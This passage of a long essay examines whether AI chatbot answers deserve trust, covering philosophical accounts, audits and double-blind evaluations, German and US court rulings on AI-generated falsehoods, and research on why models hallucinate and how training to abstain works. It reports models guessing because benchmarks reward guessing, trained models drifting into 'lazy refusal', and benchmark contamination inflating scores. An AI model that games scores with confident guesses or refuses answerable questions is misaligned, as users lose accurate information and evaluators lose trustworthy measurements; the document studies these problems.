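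Reynolds accepts that the model's text has some connection to the facts. People corrected many of the texts it learned from, and where the effects of those corrections survive training, the model inherits what he calls derivative answerability. Live answerability requires that new facts be able to affect the answer. Inherited corrections may be enough for Abraham Lincoln's year of birth, but they don't help with a rule that Heathrow changed after the model's training ended. On that question, the model is like a thermometer that got stuck last year. Searching the web or running code to see whether it works can supply a live connection, but only for the questions that the search or test bears on.

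The thermometer reply therefore refutes the claim that knowledge requires someone to vouch for each answer, but it does not show that any particular chatbot is reliable. Relying on a machine also still differs from trusting a person. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, whom Freiman and Miller quote, argues that relying on a thermometer is only as well justified as the user's own grounds for doing so, such as its past readings or its maker's reputation. By contrast, a friend who says that the clinic is open takes on part of the responsibility for the claim.

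This difference matters once somebody questions the answer. If a traveller tells her family to pack the big bottle because a chatbot said it was allowed, she has in effect vouched for the chatbot. If her sister asks how she knows, she can defend her claim by explaining why the chatbot is reliable on airport rules. Sparrow and Flenady, drawing on the philosopher John McDowell, say that "the machine said so" does not by itself justify her claim, and at most excuses her for getting it wrong.

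### Hidden and shared sources

Some sceptics are less concerned that no speaker stands behind a chatbot's claims than that the claims come without evidence. *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True* (Bailey and Schneider, 2023) compares a chatbot with a search engine. A search engine returns a list of websites that users can judge for themselves, while a chatbot returns a few paragraphs, at the time without any explanation of where the information came from. Bailey and Schneider hold that a belief is justified only if the process behind it is transparent. A person can explain a decision afterwards, but nobody can read a rationale off the billions of numbers in a model.

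This sets the standard too high. Someone who has forgotten where they learned Lincoln's year of birth cannot retrace how they came to know it either, and few people could follow the reasoning of the physicists they believe. Many chatbots now also search the web and link to pages, which Bailey and Schneider's comparison did not allow for. Their complaint still identifies a real loss. In a list of search results, a government page looks different from a forum comment or a 2019 newspaper article. A chatbot can blend all three into one paragraph in the same tone, and the reader loses the clues about which parts to doubt.

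Bailey and Schneider also fear that chatbots will draw the world's questions into "a mediocre realm of groupthink". Part of the danger is that users can mistake agreement between chatbots for confirmation. Developers train different models on much of the same public text, so the models are not independent sources, and an error that is common on the web can turn up in all of them.

Suppose a traveller asks five chatbots a yes-or-no question and all five give the same answer. Each is right 80% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. If their errors are independent, the odds that the answer is right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If all five simply repeat one source that is right 80% of the time, the probability is still 80%. Now suppose they repeat a common source on half of all questions and make independent errors on the other half. When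 all five agree, they are right only about 85% of the time, so even partial overlap can remove most of the benefit of asking more than one.

Asking the same chatbot again provides even weaker confirmation. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its court decisions were real was consulting one source twice. Repeating a question can expose a guess, however, as when OpenAI's staff got three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Disagreement between answers is therefore a useful warning, but a chatbot that gives the same answer again may only be repeating a mistake.

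Reynolds says that corrective control, his term for the ability to detect and repair a new error, requires a check that is sufficiently independent of the answer it tests. Comparing a model's answers with one another should help mainly when the problem is inconsistency. It cannot reveal, for example, that Heathrow changed its rule last week. The airport's own website is a better check than another chatbot, because the people who run the airport know its rules firsthand.

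## The view that trust depends on outside checks and accountability

People can check an AI system's answer about shampoo on an airport's website, but nobody has time to look up everything an AI system tells them. People rarely check what their doctor tells them either, because they assume that somebody has tested the doctor's competence and that a careless doctor would get into trouble. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argue that AI systems need similar support. Human experts owe part of their credibility to peer review, careers that reward truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. On this account, an AI system's trustworthiness also depends partly on the institutions around it.

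The same model could therefore deserve trust at a hospital that tests it every month on its own cases and corrects the errors, but not on a travel site that ignores complaints. This view also addresses concerns raised by both of its rivals. Reliabilists need a track record, and outside testers can supply one that the developer has not embellished. Sparrow and Flenady deny that a machine can bear responsibility, but a company can pay damages or obey a court order.

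Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made an early case for such institutions in *Truthful AI* (2021). They observed that social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud help to keep people truthful, and proposed an equivalent for AI: a standard of truthfulness, bodies that test systems against it before and after release, and training to meet it. Under this standard, systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to tell. The standard does not depend on what the system intended, so nobody has to decide whether a machine can lie. It would probably be a negligent falsehood for a chatbot with web search to say that Heathrow's limit is still 100 ml, but probably not for a model without search to say so a day after the change.

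### What a system would have to do

Marchal and colleagues ask for demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour, by which they mean behaving as an honest and careful inquirer would.

To demonstrate competence, a system would have to pass tests in a particular field before its developer released it for wide use there. Experts would supervise the tests and try to make it fail. Most existing tests use fixed questions with known answers, and Marchal and colleagues want harder ones. The system should be able to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, explain why experts disagree, and recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a fringe disputes it loudly. It should also keep up with events, so that if it learns that Leo XIV is pope, it revises its other answers that depend on who the pope is. When it gets information from another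 AI system, it should assess how trustworthy that system is.

Falsifiability means that a system states its claims in a form that others can prove wrong. On request, it should be able to list the evidence and tools it used, explain how it vetted its sources and weighed conflicting evidence, and say when its conclusion would no longer hold. The answer "Two litres, according to Heathrow's website today, but only for flights leaving from Heathrow" comes close to this standard, because it gives the traveller a page to check and warns that the limit may differ on the flight home.

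Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes out can be a plausible but untrue account of how it reached its answer. Researchers are learning to trace the computations inside models, but these methods may not work on the largest ones. Part of the requirement does not depend on them, because anyone can check whether Heathrow's website gives a two-litre limit without knowing how the model came to cite it.

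Virtuous behaviour covers being truthful, being honest about the limits of one's knowledge, and being willing to revise one's beliefs. Marchal and colleagues judge it by what a system reliably does, regardless of its internal states. Developers could encourage it by rewarding a model both for being right and for describing its uncertainty accurately, and by penalising it for misleading a person or another AI system to achieve its goal.

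Karnatak and colleagues also set three conditions, epistemic humility, epistemic access and resistance to epistemic injustice, but they apply them to one user and one answer. They hold that a system must meet all three, since an excess of one cannot make up for a lack of another.

Humility requires a system to explain what is uncertain about an answer and what the user should do about it. A generic disclaimer does not count, and the system must keep to its warning when the user pushes back. Humility differs from accuracy, because a system fails if it states a correct fact with too much certainty but can pass if it makes up a claim and flags it as unverified.

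Access requires that users can see whether a source supports the specific claim, find out why the system chose it, and challenge the answer, so a list of citations is not enough. Epistemic injustice, a term from feminist philosophy, means unfairly discounting what people know because of who they are. To resist it, a system must not dismiss the knowledge and experience of its users or of the people its answers affect.

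The two accounts overlap a good deal. Humility is one of the virtues Marchal and colleagues list, and access resembles falsifiability. They differ most over what an inspector could certify. Under the Google framework, a regulator could in principle approve a system for medical questions. Karnatak and colleagues would still ask whether the nurse reading a particular answer at two in the morning has any practical way of checking it. That question is better for the nurse but much harder to turn into a test, and Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge that they offer principles, not a scoring method. They also limit their account mainly to high-stakes professional work such as medicine, law and policy.

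### Audits, records and secret tests

Outside checks depend on auditors having enough access. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI systems. At the time, there were no agreed standards for auditing AI safety and security, and auditors could typically use only companies' public interfaces. An auditor with that kind of access can count wrong answers but cannot find out which errors the company already knew about or whether a recent fix dealt with the cause.

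Marchal and colleagues also want records of where information came from. Existing tools such as SynthID, Google's watermark, mainly indicate whether AI generated a piece of content. This is of limited use, because a photograph touched up with AI can still be accurate and a genuine one can mislead out of context. They propose cryptographically signed records of who created something, with what technology and on whose authority, along with logs of exchanges between AI systems. If two systems gave conflicting answers, a third could examine the logs. Such a record might show that a chatbot's "100 ml" came from a travel blog, which had copied it from a 2025 government page. It would not show that the government page was right when published, because a signature establishes where a claim came from, not whether it is true. Marchal and colleagues add that these records could help governments or companies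 spy on people.

Tests can also mislead if a model saw the questions during training, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of questions of a certain kind. A tester gives it 1,000 of them, but it has memorised the answers to 300 that leaked into its training data. It will get those 300 right along with 490 of the other 700, and score 79%. It will then look better than a rival that scores 75% without having seen any of the questions.

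Keeping test questions secret is hard because someone has to put them to the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the two options evaluators used to have. They could send their questions to the company, which could then see the test, or the company could give them its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves and that a competitor could copy. Companies promised not to log the questions, but evaluators had to take their word for it.

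Google DeepMind's pilot, announced in August 2026, removed the need for that promise. Each side placed its confidential material in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents private even from the company running the machine. Software called PySyft managed the submissions, had the parties approve the code, and ran the test inside the enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from the institute and from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. Anthropic and the British government's AI institute had tried the software in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

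This is a real advance on a narrow problem. The pilot shows that a company can submit its model to a test the company has not seen, which makes a high score harder to fake. It does not show that the test contains the right questions, and secrecy makes that harder to judge because outside critics cannot read the questions and point out the bad ones. The pilot also used a small, cheap model on Google's own cloud service, and Google took part voluntarily.

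### Who is liable for a false answer

Courts can hold a company accountable without its consent. In January 2026, when users typed the name of a German publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above its links. It began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the alleged scam and advised customers on how to protect themselves. Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

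The publisher and a subsidiary emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar text. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

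Google argued that it was only running a search engine. Under German case law, a search engine is liable for what other people's pages say only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. The court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also have checked it against those pages. Earlier courts had protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can use the internet without AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* also explains that if Google were not responsible for the false claims, the publishers would have had no adequate legal remedy, because the owners of the linked sites had never made those claims.

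Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can open the links. The court drew on press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a self-contained statement on its front page even if a reader could learn the truth by reading further. The court added that an overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check it.

The judges did not have to decide whether a machine can assert anything. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), they accepted that an opinion produced by AI expresses nobody's conviction and is only "the result of an algorithm". This weakened Google's claim to free speech. Hicks and colleagues could accept this description of AI and still welcome the ruling.

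The Munich ruling is an interim injunction, and Google told Reuters that it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich court's reasoning in a case described in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026). Google's AI Mode, which writes full answers to searches, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google declined to act. The court remarked that if Google had put his objections to its own AI, it would have found that the statements were false. Asking the AI is a poor test, because models readily agree with whoever is complaining. Checking the sources, as the Munich court suggested, is much better.

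Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for their AI systems' output. He cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm decision can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. But the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, and dismissed the claim because the AI summary was not false.

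A Berlin court reached the opposite result four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume maker had sued because AI Overviews named its brands alongside cheaper "scent twins" and linked to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court did not regard this as Google's own use of the trademarks, because users would see the text as a search format and a link to an ordinary search result backed each statement. The cases involve different law, one concerning reputation and the other trademarks, but the comparison suggests that a company is safer when its system stays close to its sources, which users should want too.

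American courts have required more from the person suing. In Georgia in May 2025, the radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation case against OpenAI over allegations that ChatGPT had invented about him. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judge rejected this argument because knowing one can make mistakes is not negligence, and any other rule would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been. Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. According to *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations*, OpenAI's warnings to users also ruled out a finding of actual malice.

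The contrast with Munich comes partly from what the plaintiffs wanted. The publishers asked a court to stop Google from repeating a statement, which German law allows without proof of fault, whereas Walters had to prove fault. American law is also unsettled. In July, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the activist Robert Starbuck's suit against Google (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that she left the new legal questions open. One concerns Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, which he says he learned from the chatbot itself.

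These cases concern people and companies whose names or brands appeared in an answer. They would not help a traveller who loses a bottle of shampoo because a chatbot got Heathrow's liquid limit wrong, since that error harms nobody's reputation. Lawsuits over reputation can make a company careful about one kind of falsehood, but they leave most other kinds to auditors and testers.

### Objections to outside checks

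Auditors can become too close to the companies they audit. The field is small and shares people and funding with the AI industry. A former OpenAI executive founded AVERI, and OpenMined thanks Google, Microsoft and Meta for early funding and support of PySyft. These ties do not show that anyone distorted a result, but an auditor who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Having several auditors, with funding and legal rights of access that do not depend on the company, would reduce the problem. Secret tests also help. If the developer has agreed to a system designed to stop it from seeing the questions, a friendly evaluator cannot easily pass them on, though the evaluator could still write easy ones.

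Audits also go out of date, like any other track record. Marchal and colleagues propose public logs of significant updates, so that people would at least know when an old result may no longer apply. Double-blind testing makes audits easier to repeat, because questions that have not leaked can be reused on the next model, as long as the right answers have not changed.

A deeper worry is that somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues themselves warned that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. Marchal and colleagues want the public, including experts and community representatives, to help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, though they concede that standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures. Public participation may make a standard more legitimate, but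 a majority can still be wrong about what is true.

The Munich judgment suggests a more modest answer. The court went through the overview claim by claim, separated statements of fact from opinions, and decided who had to prove each factual claim. Google had to prove most of the damaging ones. For the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency, the court thought the harm too slight to shift the burden, so the publisher had to disprove it and failed. Either side can appeal. This method works for particular claims that evidence can settle, but it is a bad way to decide whether a minimum wage reduces employment. On that question, a system's explanation of why experts disagree, which Marchal and colleagues demand, is more useful than a verdict.

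Liability might also make companies withhold useful answers. Suppose a wrong answer does €1 of harm, which the company must pay, and the company earns 2 cents per answer. It will lose money on any kind of question that its system gets wrong more than 2% of the time, and will do better to refuse. But if a right answer is worth 50 cents to the user, answering does more good than harm until the error rate reaches one in three. The company would refuse questions with error rates between 2% and one in three because it pays for all of the harm and collects little of the benefit.

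This is a strong argument against making companies pay for every error. AEI, an American think tank, defends the Georgia ruling on related grounds, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and to work on reducing errors. Warnings are the weaker part of that defence. A notice that the system can make mistakes costs the company nothing and barely counts as a warning by Karnatak and colleagues' standard. It applies equally to every answer, so users can't use it to decide which one to doubt.

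The German orders also forbid only particular statements about particular people, after those people had complained and Google had failed to put things right. That is much narrower than penalizing every error. The Munich court left open whether Google must check its overviews before anyone complains. A duty that broad could well lead to refusals, but a duty to respond to complaints need not. By the time the court ruled, searches for the publisher's name with "scam" still produced an AI Overview, but the new text warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

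## Whether false answers can be trained away

A company that may have to pay for false answers has a reason to train its model to stop giving them, but this has proved difficult. In the best-known analysis of the problem, Kalai and colleagues (2025) compared language models to students guessing in an exam. They argue that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that later training fails to remove them all because the usual tests reward guessing. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added experiments with commercial models.

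### Producing statements and judging them

Someone who could produce only true statements would also be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. A language model gives every text a probability, so anyone can use it as a judge by setting a cut-off, accepting texts with a higher probability as valid and rejecting the rest as errors. The test for this judge is half valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. The theorem is that a model that does badly as a judge must also do badly as a writer:

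e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

- e is the model's error rate, meaning the probability that a text it produces is an error.
- m is the share of the test that the model misclassifies as a judge.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. The cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) concerns the texts above the cut-off. It is the gap between how often the model produces one of them and how often they occur in the kind of text it learns from.

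Suppose one person's birthday is not in the model's training data, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. The judge is therefore wrong on the valid half of the test, and m is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

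The factor of 2 comes from the way the test is built. When the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. When the judge rejects a true statement, the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. If δ is small, the model has to produce texts at or below this cut-off about as often as they occur in real text. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, and the rest must be errors.

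Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model produced the texts above the cut-off too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that correction. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns how often a model produces certain texts, not whether the confidence it states to a user matches its accuracy.

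### Birthdays that appear once

The judge makes more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text can recognise a misspelt word it has never seen before, but birthdays follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes between systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model can only learn by observing them.

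Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many arbitrary facts a model has missed. They divide the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training examples by the total number of examples, which gives the singleton rate. If the training text mentions birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%. By Turing's reasoning, about 20% of future mentions will then be of people whose birthday has not appeared in the training text at all. The model can only guess these birthdays, and nearly every guess will be wrong, so a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

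The birthdays that appear only once in the training data matter because their number indicates how many birthdays never appear there. The model may well give the correct date for the ones that appear once, and the theorem does not imply otherwise.

The figure of 20% is also a simplification. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

e ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

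where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while 100 million guarantee about 18%. For large bodies of text the bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is hardly higher than the singleton rate.

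According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Miao and Kearns ran simulations in which they varied how much of the training data was novel, and the hallucination rate changed as the theory predicted. The theory also fits the everyday experience that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or the capital of a country wrong, since both appear many times in the training data.

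The singleton rate explains invented references less well. Authors, publishers and libraries all list the same books and articles, so few titles should appear only once, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because models store titles less reliably than a database would. They also give letter counting as an example of a fault in the model. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but no model can work out a birthday it has not learned, so the singleton rate sets a minimum only for errors about facts like birthdays.

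### Why guessing survives later training

Instruction and preference training, which follow pretraining, reduce false answers, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues think false answers persist partly because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore scores more on average than "I don't know" if it has any chance of being right. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

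Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user may get 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

Such grading can favour the less truthful of two systems. Kalai and colleagues showed this by comparing two of OpenAI's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them obscure.

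| Result, as a share of all questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes out two points ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and an error would lose t/(1−t) points. With t at 0.75, an error loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident in its answer should then abstain, because guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Under ordinary grading, where errors score 0, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

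| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score of a guess with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

A model that answers with confidence q has an expected score of (q − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when q is greater than t. The penalty therefore makes it best for the model to be honest about its confidence. With t at 0.5, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results score −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini's score −51. This reverses their ranking, and both score lower than a program that never answers, which would get zero.

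Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations use. Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate test of hallucination if hundreds of other tests still reward guessing. They want the penalty stated so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. When they repeated the comparison for *Nature*, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered and got fewer right than o4-mini, 16.0% against 20.6%. When the instructions made clear that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% unanswered and got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%.

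They also tried a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did not, the system replied "I don't know". With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 71% to 61% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method raised the scores of all four models tested.

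However, stating the rule alone did not make the models cautious enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when they lost 3 or 9 points for each error, so they would have done better by never answering. Developers can use new scoring rules to detect this overconfidence, but they still have to train it out.

These results show that accuracy tests penalise a useful method, but not that such tests are the main reason models guess. Preference training also encourages guessing when raters favour confident answers. Developers evidently do not always choose the model with the higher score, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate than its predecessor on this test.

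### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. They reject the claim that language models will always hallucinate, though people sometimes cite this work as proof of it. A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

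The theorem allows for such a program because of δ. A model that imitates its training text has to answer about as often as that text does, whether or not it has the facts. If it replies "I don't know" to every question about birthdays, its error rate is zero, but it gives that reply far more often than ordinary text does, so δ is close to 1 and the formula no longer guarantees any errors. The result therefore applies to models that must keep answering, and a model can avoid the errors by abstaining.

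Others have argued on broader grounds that hallucination is inevitable. Xu and colleagues used results about the limits of computation to show that no program can learn every possible function from questions to correct answers. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts the conclusion but objects to the proof, partly because it assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer. The paper argues instead that hallucination is a by-product of generalising from past experience in a world that can always produce something new. It also discusses a reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who argue that errors can be unavoidable in theory but rare enough to ignore in practice.

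The shampoo question supports both sides. Older text could not have shown that Heathrow would change its rule, so "100 ml" was a sensible generalisation from it. But a system could still have avoided misleading anyone by warning that its information might be out of date.

The same example shows a weakness in how the theorem treats truth. Kalai and colleagues classify every plausible text as either valid or an error. "The limit is 100 ml" was valid at Heathrow in 2025 but an error there in 2026, and it is still correct at some other airports. They acknowledge that some errors depend on what the user meant, as when someone asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their framework also counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as one with twenty. It has no category for answers that mislead with true numbers, as ChatGPT's answer about extreme weather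 did.

*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends. In that framework, a model has no reliable way to separate facts from falsehoods outside its training text. This is a fair description of birthdays the model has not seen, but not of a claim that a woman published a novel three years before she was born, which a model could reject without having seen her biography. The general theorem can handle such cases, because a model that spots the contradiction will be better at judging whether claims are true, but the singleton result assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, so it does not cover them.

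### Training a model to abstain

Abstaining would prevent errors, but training a model to abstain at the right moments is a separate problem. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the training procedure makes those with higher rewards more likely. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests can serve directly as the reward.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an initial attempt that used the proposed wording and penalties but did not work. The trained model refused about equally often whatever threshold the instructions set. It also refused too much at a threshold of zero, where refusing can never raise the score.

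*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the standard training algorithm. The algorithm has the model attempt a question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight attempts are right, and the penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. The division erases this difference, and each wrong attempt counts as −1.73 at both thresholds. Without the division, the figures are −1.5 and −7.5. The researchers left that step out. They also shrank the rewards for high thresholds as training went on, so that the largest penalties would not outweigh the rest.

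The trained model, a small one called Qwen3-4B, did respond to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. These averages imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10 per hundred questions and right answers from roughly 55 to 41, so the model lost about 14 right answers to avoid about 16 wrong ones.

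The model did much worse on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, it got fewer than 5% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it was allowed to abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points. The thresholds averaged only 45%, so the largest possible average shortfall was 45 points. A larger model did little better. The method failed on the kind of question where the theory of singletons predicts the most hallucinations, and where users most need a model to abstain.

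Other methods train a model to state its confidence and let the user decide whether to trust the answer. He and colleagues compared their method with one of these, RLCR. It scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. This rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.2 if it states 100%. In their tests, though, the trained model gave its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points.

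A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning of the model itself, using one mid-sized model. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain under the study's limited training budget. The separate component did better than a filter based on the model's own rating of its answers. On a set of trivia questions, it raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a different set of questions, it still beat the filter but scored worse than never answering. A component trained to judge a model's answers to one kind of question may not judge its answers to another kind reliably, which is another instance of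 the reference-class problem.

Training can also make a model refuse too readily. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search for information in several steps. Refusing takes much less work than searching, so these models drift towards what the paper calls "lazy refusal". The paper's method lowers the reward for refusing when refusals become too common. *CalibraRL* (2026) studies a model that answers from retrieved documents. The model sometimes replied "I don't know" to questions it answered correctly on other attempts. It was also overconfident. Its confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average, and it gave many of its wrong answers with more than 80% confidence.

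### The cost in lost answers

Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that better rewards will solve the problem (*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, 2026). To abstain well, a model has to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Calibration does not guarantee this, since a calibrated model may state the same confidence in every answer.

They illustrate the tradeoff with a simulated model that is well calibrated and gets 25% of questions wrong. To bring its errors down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. It would then answer about 36 out of a hundred questions correctly, instead of 75.

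The size of this loss depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance and 1 when the separation is perfect. The simulated model scores 0.71, and published results for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85, the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

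Many of those published results come from older models. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on Gemini 3 Pro suggests a better tradeoff, since it removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and only 14% of the right ones. But it left 9% of the questions with a wrong answer. Removing those would probably mean losing more right answers for each error removed, because they are the errors the model made twice. Some researchers also think that models contain more information about what is true than current methods can extract. Yona and colleagues agree that looking for better methods could help, but doubt that it will succeed for every obscure fact.

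Yona and colleagues recommend that models hedge when unsure, rather than answer flatly or refuse. If a model is right about 60% of the time on some group of questions, refusing them all withholds the correct answers along with the errors. Answering "I think so, but I'm not sure" keeps the correct answers and warns the user that any answer may be wrong. Yona and colleagues would no longer call a hedged error a hallucination, but this understates the problem, because the user still receives a false statement and has to deal with it. Hedging is sensible when the stakes are low or the facts are easy to look up. For example, a traveller asking about the liquid limit would find "probably 100 ml, but check with the airport" more useful than a refusal.

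A hedge of this kind indicates only whether the model would give the same answer again, so it doesn't flag mistakes the model repeats every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and see no remedy except giving the model more knowledge.

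## How often current systems give wrong answers

Between September and November 2026, one group of testers failed 2% to 4% of the best AI systems' answers, while another failed 57% of the average system's. Both groups tested recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the tests must account for much of the gap. A chatbot could easily pass a test that asks for the liquid limit at Heathrow and accepts "two litres", but do badly on one that asks what a traveller needs to know about liquids and fails any answer that leaves out the rules for the flight home.

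### Facts that only an expert would know

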